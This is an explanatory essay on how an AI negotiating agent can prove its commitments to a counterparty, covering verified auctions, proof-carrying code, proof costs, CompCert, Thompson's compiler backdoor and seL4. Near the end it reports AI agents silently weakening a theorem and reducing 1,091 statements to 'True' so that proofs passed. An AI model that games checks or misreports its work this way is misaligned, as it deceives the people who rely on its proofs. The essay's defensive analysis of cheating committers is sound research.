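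These proofs are about a Coq description of the auction, and even that description needs careful reading. The formula for a Vickrey bidder's profit uses a number that the paper defines as the second-highest bid in the whole list. For a bidder who comes second, that number is its own bid, and the formula counts it as having bought the item, though it did not. The lemmas make sense if the number means the highest bid from anyone else, which is presumably what the researchers intended, but a proof checker cannot detect the difference.

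A year later, Bai, Tadjouddine and Guo (2014), in *Enabling Automatic Certification of Online Auctions*, tried to connect the proofs to a running auction. They described an auction service in OWL-S, a language for web services, ran it with software agents, and worked out how to translate such descriptions into Coq. They left the proof that the translation is sound for future work, so a buyer who checked the Coq proof would still lack a proof about the running service.

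### Proofs that bidders need not follow

Few bidders could follow the proof for a complicated auction, and the organisers' assurance may not persuade them. *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2016) cites evidence from school admissions in Denver and New Orleans, where officials told parents to list schools in their true order of preference. This was the best strategy, but few of the parents researchers interviewed trusted the advice. In an Israeli system that matched psychology students to graduate programmes, nearly 20% of applicants obviously misstated their preferences, although they had nothing to gain by it. The paper proposes a formal proof that bidders can check by machine without understanding it.

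Barthe and colleagues tested the idea on a difficult mechanism, whose original proof was a research result that Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian published in 2011. The mechanism takes any algorithm that picks an outcome from people's reports and makes it Bayesian incentive compatible, meaning that honest reporting gives each person the best result on average, provided that the others are honest too and their private preferences come from a known distribution.

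The mechanism replaces each person's report with a stand-in before the algorithm sees it. To choose the stand-in, it mixes the real report with random reports from the known distribution and draws as many random stand-ins as there are reports. It then matches reports to stand-ins through a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, which extends the Vickrey auction and charges each participant for the loss it causes the others. Reporting truthfully is each participant's best strategy in that auction. The stand-ins follow the same distribution as real reports, so each person faces the distribution of opponents they expected.

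To verify this, the researchers wrote one bidder's payoff as a program and compared two runs of it. The bidder is honest in the first run and may lie in the second, and the claim is that the first payoff is at least as high. The researchers had to annotate the program with intermediate claims by hand. Software then computed the verification conditions, and automatic solvers proved all but three. The researchers proved two of these by hand in Coq. They proved the third, the claim about the distribution of stand-ins, in another proof assistant, EasyCrypt, by rewriting the program in stages until it was plainly a single random draw. For the VCG auction on its own, the solvers proved every condition once the program was annotated.

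The claim that A will refuse is of a simpler kind, because a single run can disprove it, with no need to compare what the program did with what it would have done if B had behaved differently.

As with Bai's auctions, the proof covers a model, here a program that calculates payoffs under an idealized version of the mechanism. It doesn't cover the software that takes bids and collects payments. Gallego Arias, one of the team, later criticized the method in a paper with a new co-author. *A Foundational Framework for the Specification and Verification of Mechanism Design* (Jouvelot and Gallego Arias, 2022) points out that the custom tools and solvers are hard to trust and don't produce proofs that a small independent checker can examine. The tools also rely on many unproved axioms, which might contradict one another. These defects are serious for a suspicious counterparty.

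Their alternative is a library of auctions written entirely in Coq, so that a participant needs to understand only the statement proved and can choose its own checker. They also narrowed the gap between theory and implementation by first proving that honesty is optimal in a general VCG auction, then showing that an efficient algorithm for selling advertising slots on search pages gives matching results for matching bids. The algorithm therefore inherits the guarantee, as long as the best allocation is unique. A could likewise prove its refusal for a simple program, then show that its faster, messier one always gives the same replies.

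### From the model to the running program

In *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code* (2013), Caminati, Kerber and colleagues studied auctions in which people bid on bundles of goods. They proved that every valid set of bids leads to exactly one well-defined outcome. They wrote the proofs by hand in the proof assistant Isabelle, which checked them and then generated a Scala program from the verified definitions. The proofs did not address whether bidders should be honest.

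Isabelle can't generate code from a textbook definition such as "the allocation with the highest total value", because the definition gives no method for finding that allocation. Caminati and colleagues therefore wrote a separate algorithm, but when they published they were still working on the proof that it always finds the right answer. The generated code also needs a wrapper, ordinary software that converts users' input into the form the verified code requires. The team warns that the wrapper is unverified and could introduce errors.

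A dishonest committer could evade a valid proof by putting a wrapper around the verified program. Suppose the wrapper reads an offer of 40 in B's message and passes the number 70 to the verified six-line program. That program correctly accepts 70 and its proof remains valid, but A has accepted 40. B should therefore insist that the commitment property refer to the messages that enter and leave A's whole program, not to a variable x inside it.

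AI has since taken over much of the manual work. In *EconCSLib*, Bei, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe a library for the proof assistant Lean that includes verified results on Vickrey and VCG auctions. They found AI very effective at routine proofs, but still needed people to check that each formal statement captured the intended economics. In a separate project also called *EconCSLib*, Garg (2026) reports that language models have fully formalized 20 research papers in Lean, with none of the code written by Garg.

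Garg found that mistakes were most common in translating a paper's claims into Lean. For example, the formal version sometimes assumed what it was supposed to prove. People had checked only a few of the translations. For the rest, the project relied on Codex, the AI agent that wrote them, and Garg warns that Codex may repeat its own mistakes when it judges them. This level of checking may be good enough for papers by honest researchers, but B is dealing with somebody who would profit from a bad translation. B therefore has one more reason to write the commitment property and its underlying definitions itself.

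## What does it cost to produce and check the proof?

In a negotiation, B would normally write the commitment property, A would find a proof of it, and B would check that proof. AI has made proofs much easier to find, so B's share of the work now matters more.

### Writing the statement

Even a one-page commitment property can be hard to get right. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argued in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications and models become the bottleneck.

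One of their examples is the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). An AI system that translated the claim into Lean made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition is never met and the false claim becomes provable. A could do the same on purpose. If its definition of "offer" allowed only amounts of 70 or more, then "the program rejects every offer below 70" would be true of any program.

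B can ask an AI system to draft the formal statement, but somebody should read the draft closely. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose formal statements compiled 89.5% of the time but matched the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time. B could at least reuse the work across many negotiations by keeping one set of definitions and changing only the number 70. Necula and Lee's operating system similarly publishes a single policy that applies to every program it receives.

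### Why finding is harder than checking

Suppose A's program has an extra line that accepts 50 if any message contains positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n > 2, such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. No such numbers exist. This is Fermat's Last Theorem, and Andrew Wiles published a proof of it in 1995. The line therefore never takes effect, and the program keeps A's commitment. But A can't prove that the program keeps it without proving the theorem, and nobody had a complete machine-checkable proof of the theorem until August 2026.

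The program also has to do exact arithmetic, because with 64-bit numbers the line does let it break its commitment. The cube of 2²² is 2⁶⁶, which wraps around to 0, so a message with a = 2²², b = c = 1 and n = 3 passes the test.

There is no general limit on how hard a proof can be to find. No computable rule, however fast it grows, can take the length of a statement and give a maximum length for its shortest proof. If one could, a program could find out whether a statement has a proof by checking every string up to that maximum. Every true statement of the form "program M stops on input x" has a proof, since one can write out the whole run. So, if the logic proves nothing false, the program could decide for every M and x whether M stops on x, which Turing showed to be impossible. Some short statements are therefore provable in principle but have no proof short enough for any computer to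 store. A's promise to pay B once M has finished may be one of them.

Checking is mechanical, but a long proof has many steps, some with long calculations. Lean can save time on a calculation by running compiled code and accepting the answer. The recipient then also has to trust the compiler, as Ilunga (2026) pointed out in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*.

### Smaller proofs and busier checkers

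The proofs for the 1996 packet filters took a millisecond or two to check, but proofs that include every step become bulky for larger programs. In 2001 Necula and Shree Rahul found a way to leave out most of the steps. Their checker searches for the proof, and the program's author sends only a string of bits, called an oracle, that indicates which rule to try when several might apply. The oracle needs no bits where only one rule fits. If the oracle is bad, the search fails and the recipient rejects the program. For proofs that compiled Java programs respected their data types, the oracles averaged 12% of the size of the code, about a thirtieth of the size of earlier proofs.

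A three-year European project applied proof-carrying code to memory use, so that the owner of a handheld device, for example, could know that a downloaded program would fit in its memory. In *Mobile Resource Guarantees Evaluation Paper*, Sannella, Hofmann and colleagues describe a simple version that counts allocations. Adding an item to a list counts as one allocation, the counts for consecutive steps are added together, and a function that can end up calling itself may not allocate anything. These rules give the recipient a fixed upper bound on allocations. The project's compiler worked out more refined bounds and turned the reasoning into a proof.

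The project's certificates were about 22–32% of the size of the code, compared with a commonly quoted target of 20%. They were small because each was a script of commands for Isabelle, which filled in the steps. The recipient therefore had to run Isabelle's entire higher-order logic system, and Sannella and colleagues acknowledged that this enlarged the trusted computing base. Accepting a script from an adversary is also risky, because its commands can start a search that takes very long or never ends.

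More recent work concerns eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside the Linux kernel, as the packet filters did. Linux already analyses each one before loading it, without any proof, but its analysis is imprecise and rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (2026) gives the example of a program that writes u bytes at the start of an 800-byte buffer, then at most 800 − u bytes immediately after them. The second write can't run past the end, because u + (800 − u) = 800. But an analysis that keeps a separate range for each number records only that each could be as large as 800, so it has to allow for a total of 1,600.

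A proof can supply the missing fact. Linux collects the instructions that affect the failed check and writes the formula "P and not C", where P describes what holds on that path through the program and C is the safety condition. A proof that this formula can never be true shows that the write is safe. In one system that *Keel* describes, the eBPF Certificate Framework, Linux sends the formula to an automatic solver outside the operating-system kernel, and a checker inside the kernel verifies the solver's proof. In another, Proof-Carrying BPF, the compiler predicts which formulas will arise and puts the proofs in the program file.

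B could divide the work in the same way. Its own tool would handle the easy parts of A's program, and A would need to prove only the conditions that the tool could not. If A prepared those proofs in advance, as in the compiler-based system, B would not have to wait for a solver during the talks.

### What AI has changed

Proofs about real software used to take experts months or years. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the verified C compiler CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq. Category Labs proved a smaller result that is closer to A's promise to pay B: in a model of its blockchain, any transaction the network accepts can pay its fees. This took four person-weeks in July 2025, when AI agents were much less useful for such work.

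By October 2026, proofs were being produced on a larger scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are about compiled code, as Necula and Lee's were, and total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

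The statements came from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. Each test was automatically converted into a formal statement about all inputs up to a certain size. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 such programs exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. The proofs use a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They don't cover library code that no test calls, or wrong answers that trigger no assertion.

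The size limit would matter for a commitment. If A's program provably rejected low offers only while its input stayed under 64 MB, A's owner could send it a 65 MB message that let it accept one. B should ask for a program that discards any input of 64 MB or more, with a proof that it does.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a typical proof size of 600,000 lines of Rocq for 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. It also reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a data-compression format, follows the published specification. This proof is closer to what A needs because it covers what the code does as well as the absence of crashes.

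The largest Lean proof so far is of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reported that dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, with only occasional high-level instructions from people, and that it uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines. The agents produced about six billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculated that the tokens would cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model, though Anthropic presumably paid less.

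Checking the proof is much faster than finding it was, but it still takes a lot of computation. In an assessment published in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, Claude put the time to build the whole proof from scratch at 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GiB of memory. If every core were busy throughout, that would be about 563 core-hours. Some of this work is avoidable, because the agents worked on theorems separately and duplicated material that then has to be checked repeatedly. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are verbatim copies of material elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

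These figures allow a crude estimate for a negotiating agent of 18,000 instructions. At the libraries' rate, its proof would be 600,000 lines long. At the Fermat project's rate of about 23,000 lines per core-hour, B would need 26 core-hours to check it, or a little over three hours on eight cores. Lines of Rocq and Lean are not directly comparable, so the true checking time could be several times longer or shorter. The six-line program from the previous section would take almost no time to check.

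### Who pays?

It makes sense for A to pay for finding the proof, since A wrote the program and wants B to believe it. If A would otherwise settle for 50, the proof raises its share by at most 20, so A shouldn't spend more than 20 on it. But a proof that covers every history of offers can be reused, so a firm that negotiates a thousand times with the same program can spread the cost over all thousand deals.

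B pays for checking, and the value of a check depends on what B believes beforehand. Suppose again that B puts the probability that A is bound at p, and that A can send a valid proof exactly when it is bound. With the check, B earns 30 from a bound A and 50 from an unbound one, for an average of 30p + 50(1 − p). Without it, B earns the larger of 30 and 50(1 − p). The check is worth the difference, which is greatest at p = 0.4, where checking raises B's average from 30 to 42. B should therefore never spend more than 12 on checking, and no more than 2 if it is already 90% sure that A is bound.

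### When the deadline comes first

Nobody can reliably predict how long a proof search will take. On the fifth morning of the Fermat project, the agents still allowed one to three weeks in their shared plan to finish a major ingredient, a theorem of Barry Mazur's, but they finished it that evening. Delays are just as possible. Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively.

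If time runs out, B has to treat the claim as unproved and use its own estimate of p. An honest A that has already handed control to the program then risks getting no deal. A should therefore find the proof before it commits, preferably before the talks begin. If the proof isn't ready, A can still negotiate in the ordinary way.

A late change to the program can require more proof work, and even a change to the proof tools can create a lot of work. When the Fermat project moved to a newer version of Lean and its main library, 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files needed individual repair.

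Partial evidence might help B when a full proof isn't available. Sannella and colleagues planned to study exchanges in which the supplier and the user of a program go through several rounds and the user becomes more confident with each one, but they had only started on this when the project ended. If A were dishonest, it would matter a great deal who chose the parts to prove, because A could prove 99 branches of its program and leave the hundredth, which lets it break the commitment, until after the deadline.

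### Proofs that are too big to check

A committer could also exploit the length of a proof. A might add the Fermat line to its program and attach all 13 million lines of proof an hour before the deadline. The proof would be valid, but B could not finish checking it in time. With even less effort, a cheat could copy a long valid proof and add a false last step. B would then compute for hours before finding the error. B could also receive many bad proofs. Anthropic recounts that when a prize for proving Fermat's theorem was announced in 1908, 621 incorrect attempts followed within a year.

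B can protect itself by announcing limits on file size, memory and checking time before A starts work. If a proof exceeds any limit, B stops checking and treats the claim as unproved. Even very low limits can't make B accept a false claim. Some honest committers' proofs will exceed the limits, but they know the limits in advance and can often simplify their programs. For example, an honest A has no reason to keep the Fermat line, and without it the proof is a few lines long.

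B has to enforce the limits from outside the proof. Lean has its own limit on computation, but a proof file can change it. About 11,700 files in the Fermat project do so, some raising it to 2,000 times the default and others removing it. These files use the setting legitimately, but a dishonest author could use it too. B should run the checker under time and memory limits set by B's operating system, which A's files can't alter.

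It also helps if B asks for the finished proof instead of a script that searches for one, because A's computer then does the searching and B only has to check the steps. Leo de Moura, Lean's creator, told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that users can export Lean proofs as data and check them with other checkers. B could also charge for its time by taking a deposit from A that covers the check and returning it only if the proof passes within the limits.

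## Does the proof survive compilation?

Suppose B has checked A's proof and found it valid. If the proof is about C source code, it doesn't yet cover the machine code that the compiler produces and A's computer runs. If the compiler changes what the program does, A's commitment can be false even though the proof is valid.

### A back door that no source file contains

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) explained how to hide such a change from anyone who reads source code. He first added a few lines to a C compiler so that, when it compiled the Unix login program, it produced a version that accepted either the user's real password or one that Thompson knew. The login program's source stayed clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed the extra lines.

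Thompson removed those lines by exploiting the fact that the C compiler is written in C, so each version has to compile the next. He gave the harmless example of the symbol \v, which stands for a vertical tab, character number 11. To add this symbol to the compiler, a programmer has to write the number 11 into the source and compile it once. The programmer can then replace the 11 with \v, and every later compiler will still translate the symbol correctly, although the source no longer contains the number.

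The back door worked the same way. Thompson added a second trap that recognized the compiler's own source and inserted both traps into the result. After compiling this version once, he could delete both traps from the source. Anyone who then compiled the clean source with the bugged compiler got another bugged compiler.

A could use a compiler that recognizes the line comparing an offer with 70 and adds code that accepts 50 when given a password. The source code and the commitment property would stay the same, so the proof would still pass. B can avoid A's compiler by compiling the source itself and insisting that A run exactly the resulting machine code. But B's compiler may also contain a trap, and because A still writes the source, A can look for bugs in that compiler to exploit.

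### Proving one step of a compiler

CompCert is a compiler for a large subset of C, with a machine-checked proof that it preserves what programs do. The version Leroy described in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* in 2009 produces assembly language for the PowerPC, a processor popular in avionics. It translates programs in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages, each a little closer to the machine. The early passes simplify C's loops and make type conversions explicit. Later ones optimize a graph of simple instructions, assign values to registers, put the instructions in order and lay out memory for function calls.

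Leroy gave each language a formal semantics, which is a set of rules for what its programs do, and proved separately that each pass preserves a program's behaviour. These proofs combine into one for the whole chain, because two consecutive passes that each preserve behaviour also preserve it together. Proofs make up 76% of CompCert's Rocq code, and definitions of the compiler's algorithms make up 14%.

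Register allocation is a good example of how a pass is proved correct. Before this pass, a program can use any number of temporary variables, but a processor has only a few registers, so several temporaries may have to share one. The table shows the pass applied to a simple version of A's program, where t1 and t2 are temporaries and r3 is a register.

| Line | Before the pass | After the pass | Temporaries still needed when the line starts |
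|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the offer into t1 | Read the offer into r3 | none |
| 2 | If t1 < 70, skip to line 5 | If r3 < 70, skip to line 5 | t1 |
| 3 | Set t2 to "accept" | Set r3 to "accept" | none |
| 4 | Skip to line 6 | Skip to line 6 | t2 |
| 5 | Set t2 to "reject" | Set r3 to "reject" | none |
| 6 | Send t2 | Send r3 | t2 |

The proof compares the two versions as they run side by side. They must be at the same line and have the same memory contents. Leroy also required each temporary to equal its register, but only if the program may still use the temporary's current value. Requiring this of every temporary would fail at line 6 when the offer is 40, because t1 is still 40 and r3 already contains "reject". That mismatch is harmless because the program never reads t1 again.

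Leroy then proved, for each kind of instruction, that if the two versions agree in this sense before a step, they agree after it, and the step produces the same input or output in both. By induction, they read the same offers and send the same replies however long they run. This is called a simulation argument. In other passes, one step of the original may correspond to several steps of the translation.

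Deciding which temporaries should share a register is difficult, and Leroy didn't prove that the code for this is correct. Instead, a simple checker, which has been proved correct, checks whether the code has assigned different registers to temporaries needed at the same time. If the check fails, CompCert stops without producing a program.

### What carries over to the machine code

Let S be the source program and M the compiled code. A behaviour is what the outside world can observe of a run. It consists of the sequence of inputs and outputs, together with whether the program stops, runs forever or "goes wrong". A program goes wrong if it performs an operation that the language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. CompCert's semantic preservation theorem applies whenever the compiler succeeds:

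*If no behaviour of S goes wrong, then every behaviour of M is also a behaviour of S.*

To use the theorem, A states its commitment as a property of inputs and outputs: the program never sends "accept" in reply to an offer below 70. A then proves that S never goes wrong and that every behaviour of S has this property. By the theorem, every behaviour of M is also a behaviour of S, so it has the property too. The same argument works for any property of behaviours, so A can use the theorem for new commitments without proving anything more about the compiler.

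A promise to eventually pay B also carries over, because a behaviour includes outputs that come late in the run, and the compiled code can't loop forever where the source would stop. A statement about a variable inside the program might not carry over, since the compiler can remove the variable.

B must make sure A has proved that S never goes wrong. Suppose that A's program stores messages in an array with 100 places and doesn't check for a 101st. In the formal semantics, the program goes wrong at the 101st message and never replies again, so a carelessly written formula for the commitment would still hold. On a real machine, that message might overwrite the next item in memory, which could be the limit of 70.

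*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) mentions a case in which an undefined operation led a compiler to remove a safety check from Google's Native Client, a sandbox for untrusted programs. A routine rewrite of the C code had introduced the operation 1<<32, which C leaves undefined when integers have 32 bits. The compiler was therefore free to do anything with it, and turned the check into an instruction that does nothing.

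CompCert's theorem doesn't cover timing. A behaviour records the order of inputs and outputs but not how long they take, so a proof that A pays within a day doesn't carry over to the compiled program. A proof that the program takes equally long to reject every offer, which A might want so that B learns nothing from the delays, doesn't carry over either.

The theorem also doesn't cover memory limits. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, note that CompCert assumes a program's requests for memory always succeed. An optimization proved correct could therefore, in theory, delete the code that handles a failed request, though they know of none that does. Like other crashes, running out of memory could stop a program from keeping a promise to pay, but not from keeping a promise to refuse.

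### What random testing found

Yang and colleagues tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each print a number calculated from the final values of their variables. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If one result printed a different number from the majority, the compiler that produced it probably had a bug. This works only if each program has a single correct output. The C standard they used has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of behaviour where the compiler may choose among several options, so Csmith has to avoid these or ensure that the choice makes no difference.

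Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two open-source compilers they tested most. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC distributed with Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a comparison so that 1 came out greater than 255. A similar error in A's program could make it treat an offer of 40 as larger than one of 70. Turning off optimization reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since 11 of the wrong-code bugs in GCC and LLVM appeared with it off.

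CompCert had bugs too, six of them in the unproved front end, which prepares the C source for the proved passes. One of these made CompCert treat −1 as greater than a value that could only be 0 or 1. Two other bugs produced assembly instructions with numbers too large to fit, which the assembler rejected. The researchers found no errors in CompCert's optimizing passes, though they found some in those of every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, after about six CPU-years of testing, CompCert's development version was the only one of these compilers for which Csmith could find no wrong code.

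This is good evidence that proofs prevent accidental errors, but only weak evidence that they prevent sabotage. Random programs would almost certainly never trigger a backdoor like Thompson's, which takes effect only when the compiler compiles one particular program.

### What CompCert leaves to trust

CompCert's proof covers the translation from a data structure built from the C source to one that represents assembly instructions. Monniaux and Boulmé examined the code that runs before and after this translation. Beforehand, mostly unproved code reads and simplifies the source. Afterwards, unproved code expands some instructions into several and prints the result as text, which an ordinary assembler and linker turn into an executable file.

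Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs in the proved parts. Most of the bugs they list were in the code that expands and prints instructions. In CompCert-KVX, a variant for another processor, the instruction "nand" (true unless both inputs are true) came out as "and", which means the opposite. On four kinds of processor, an error in the code for copying blocks of memory could produce a wrong program without warning. Such bugs survived because programs rarely use those instructions.

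But A can exploit compiler bugs on purpose. The nand bug appeared only when the source contained the unusual expression ~(a & b). If A knew about it and B didn't, A could use that expression in the test for low offers. The proof about the source would be correct, but an unmodified copy of the compiler would produce code that broke the commitment. So the low rate of accidental failures may make CompCert look safer for B than it is.

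Monniaux and Boulmé also assume that CompCert's designers would not deliberately exploit flaws in the proof assistant. That assumption is reasonable for the official version, but not for a modified copy supplied by A. B should therefore get CompCert from the project itself and build it from source. Rocq rechecks the proof during each such build, according to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026). The nuclear platform's software uses none of CompCert's unproved extensions, and B could require the same of A's source.

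Rebuilding CompCert doesn't rule out Thompson's attack. Rocq's extraction feature translates the proved compiler into OCaml, and the OCaml compiler then makes it executable. Extraction is unproved, though Monniaux and Boulmé know of no extraction bug that could make CompCert produce wrong code. A trap in the OCaml compiler could put a back door into CompCert, which could then put one into A's program, even if all the proofs were valid.

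### Checking the machine code instead

B could ask for a proof about the machine code itself, as in proof-carrying code. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026) is a recent example for the low-level code that Ethereum runs.

A verified compiler can help A produce such a proof. Leroy noted that it can be turned, at least in theory, into a compiler that supplies a proof with its output. A would combine the proof about its source, CompCert's theorem, and a calculation showing that CompCert translates this source into exactly this code. B's proof checker would repeat the calculation, so a trap in A's copy of CompCert wouldn't matter. B also wouldn't need to trust the formal semantics of C, because the final statement concerns only the compiled code. But B would still have to trust the model of the processor and the step from assembly instructions to the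 final file.

Translation validation allows the use of an unproved compiler by having a separate tool check that each program's compiled code matches its source. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) applied this to seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose C code already had a proof of correctness. The task was to show that 11,736 machine instructions did what about 9,500 lines of C specified.

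The researchers converted both versions into graphs in a common language. Each node tests a condition, updates a variable or calls a function. Automatic solvers then helped prove that the machine-code graph behaves only as the C graph allows. The tool that produced the machine-code graph proves its own output correct against a detailed model of the ARM processor. Myreen and Anthony Fox had tested that model extensively against real chips.

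With GCC at optimization level 1, the check succeeded for every function that the earlier proof covered. At level 2, seL4's standard setting, it succeeded for the vast majority of functions without loops. Level 1 makes seL4's operations 15–20% slower than level 2. The check leaves out hand-written assembly routines and some code that controls hardware directly. Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness* mentions a later version for 64-bit RISC-V processors. Sewell also adapted the approach to timing, which CompCert's theorem doesn't cover.

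Sewell and colleagues had tried compiling seL4 with CompCert, but they couldn't be sure that its formal semantics of C matched the one in seL4's Isabelle proof. A would have the same problem if its verification tool and CompCert interpreted C differently. In a comment on microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021), Gernot Heiser, who led the design of seL4, gave a more practical reason for not using CompCert: it made seL4 significantly slower than GCC did.

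Translation validation suits B because it doesn't matter who wrote the compiler. If A's compiler adds a back door, the machine code accepts an offer that the source rejects, and a sound check can't prove that the two match. However, the check can also fail on a correct translation, for example when the program has complicated loops. An honest A might have to turn off some optimizations or rewrite its program to pass.

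### Dealing with Thompson's trap

CakeML is a verified compiler for a language related to OCaml. Its developers wrote the compiler as functions in the logic of HOL4, another proof assistant. A tool translated those functions into CakeML source code and proved that the two match. The developers then ran the compiler on that source inside HOL4, which carried out every step as a logical deduction. This produced machine code for the compiler and a theorem that the code behaves as the verified compiler should. No outside compiler translates CakeML's source, so a trap in an outside compiler can't get into CakeML through translation. B still has to trust HOL4, the model of the processor, and the software that loads and runs the compiler.

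CakeML also generates machine code directly, whereas CompCert relies on an outside assembler. Monniaux and Boulmé doubt that this kind of approach is always safer, because a processor's instructions are difficult to model correctly and the OCaml compiler has many more users who would notice a mistake. They mention that CakeML once had a problem with oversized numbers in instructions, much like CompCert's.

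David Wheeler developed a way to detect Thompson's trap without a formal proof about the compiler. His method, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler that is unlikely to contain the same trap. Suppose that B has the OCaml compiler's source and an executable that was supposedly built by compiling that source with itself. B can test the executable as follows:

1. Compile the source with the second compiler. The result should behave like an honest OCaml compiler, although its machine code will probably look different.
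2. Use that result to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the new executable with the suspect one, byte for byte.

If the suspect executable matches its source, the two executables should be identical, because two compilers with the same behaviour have translated the same source. A trap like Thompson's would make them differ, unless the second compiler contained a matching trap. The test works only if the suspect compiler always produces the same output from the same input and the second compiler can compile the suspect compiler's source.

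A match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source, so B must still consider whether the source contains bugs or an openly written back door. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a test program. This supports using a second compiler to catch accidental errors, but an attacker might sabotage both.

### Compiler proofs written by AI

In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) used the AI agent Claude Code to prove one pass of the CertiCoq compiler correct. CertiCoq compiles programs from Rocq's own language into C or WebAssembly, so A could write its program and prove the commitment property in Rocq.

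The pass gives a name to every intermediate result in a program. Human experts had taken several months to prove a related pass correct. Claude used their proof as a template and produced about 7,800 lines in roughly 96 hours, compared with 5,300 lines in the human proof. Paraskevopoulou guided and reviewed the work but wrote none of the proof, apart from correcting two commands near the end of one file.

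Under the new theorem, if the source program returns "reject", so does the compiled one. The theorem covers only source programs that finish, so it wouldn't cover an agent that answers offers in an endless loop. A could avoid this problem by running the program separately for each offer.

The human-written proof handled programs that run forever by showing that the compiled program takes at least as many steps as the source. Claude found a counterexample for the new pass, in which a simple function call takes three steps in the source and only two after the pass. But it had also removed the step requirement from a theorem without saying so and proved the weaker statement. The change was noticed only during work on the final theorem, which needed that requirement.

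Wrong statements were a larger problem in *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which moved the core of CompCert from Rocq to Lean. One expert directed AI agents working in parallel, and the main work took about six weeks. The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, leaving most of the proofs for later. An audit then found that 1,091 theorem statements had been reduced to "True", which is trivial to prove. Lean had reported no errors because such statements are logically valid.

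After repeated reviews and repairs, the agents completed all 4,908 proofs on the project's list. No formal proof shows that the Lean version matches the original, but the two compilers produced identical intermediate code for all 18,807 programs that the researchers compared at optimization level 2. B would still have to trust the unproved code that runs before and after the proved passes. B would also have to trust Lean's compiler, instead of Rocq's extraction and the OCaml compiler that builds CompCert's core.

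AI agents can also improve a verified compiler without losing its guarantee. In 24 hours of active work, GPT-6 Astra produced a version of the Lean compiler whose main theorem was still proved and whose output ran 11.7% faster than the original CompCert's on a set of small tests. A might therefore offer B a compiler tuned to A's program, along with a proof. B would then have to read the compiler's theorem as carefully as the commitment property.

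## What does a verified operating-system kernel add?

Other software on the same machine could undermine A's commitment even if A's compiled program is flawless. Suppose that a deal binds A only if it carries a digital signature made with A's secret key, and A has proved that the commitment program, which uses the key, never signs a deal that leaves A less than 70. If another program on the machine can read the key, it can sign B's offer of 50 itself. It might also change the 70 to 50 in the commitment program's memory. In either case, every proof discussed so far would still be valid, but A's commitment would be feigned.

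The operating-system kernel is supposed to keep programs out of each other's memory, but ordinary kernels are too large to do this reliably. According to Heiser's *seL4* (2026), mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and Linux has about ten critical exploits a year. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reports that an internal AI model found a way to run code remotely on Linux machines without their users clicking on anything. A's owner doesn't need a bug to get around this protection, because the administrator of a Linux machine can normally read any program's memory.

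seL4, the small kernel whose compiled code Sewell and colleagues checked, makes it possible to run a machine on which no program has that power.

### Rights that no program can forge

In seL4, a program can use a resource only if it holds a capability for it. A capability is a record that identifies one object, such as a page of memory or a channel to another program, and lists what the holder may do with it. The kernel keeps these records in its own memory, where programs can't write, so no program can forge one. In Linux, permission depends mostly on which user is running a program, whereas in seL4 a program without a capability for the page that contains A's key has no way to request to read it.

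A could divide its machine like this:

| Component | What it holds capabilities for |
|---|---|
| Commitment program | Its own memory, including the page with the key; a channel to the network driver |
| Network driver | Its own memory; the network card; channels to the other two components |
| Linux, in a virtual machine | Its own memory; a channel to the network driver |

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that can run an ordinary operating system. A's owner could completely control Linux running in a virtual machine and still have no capability for the key.

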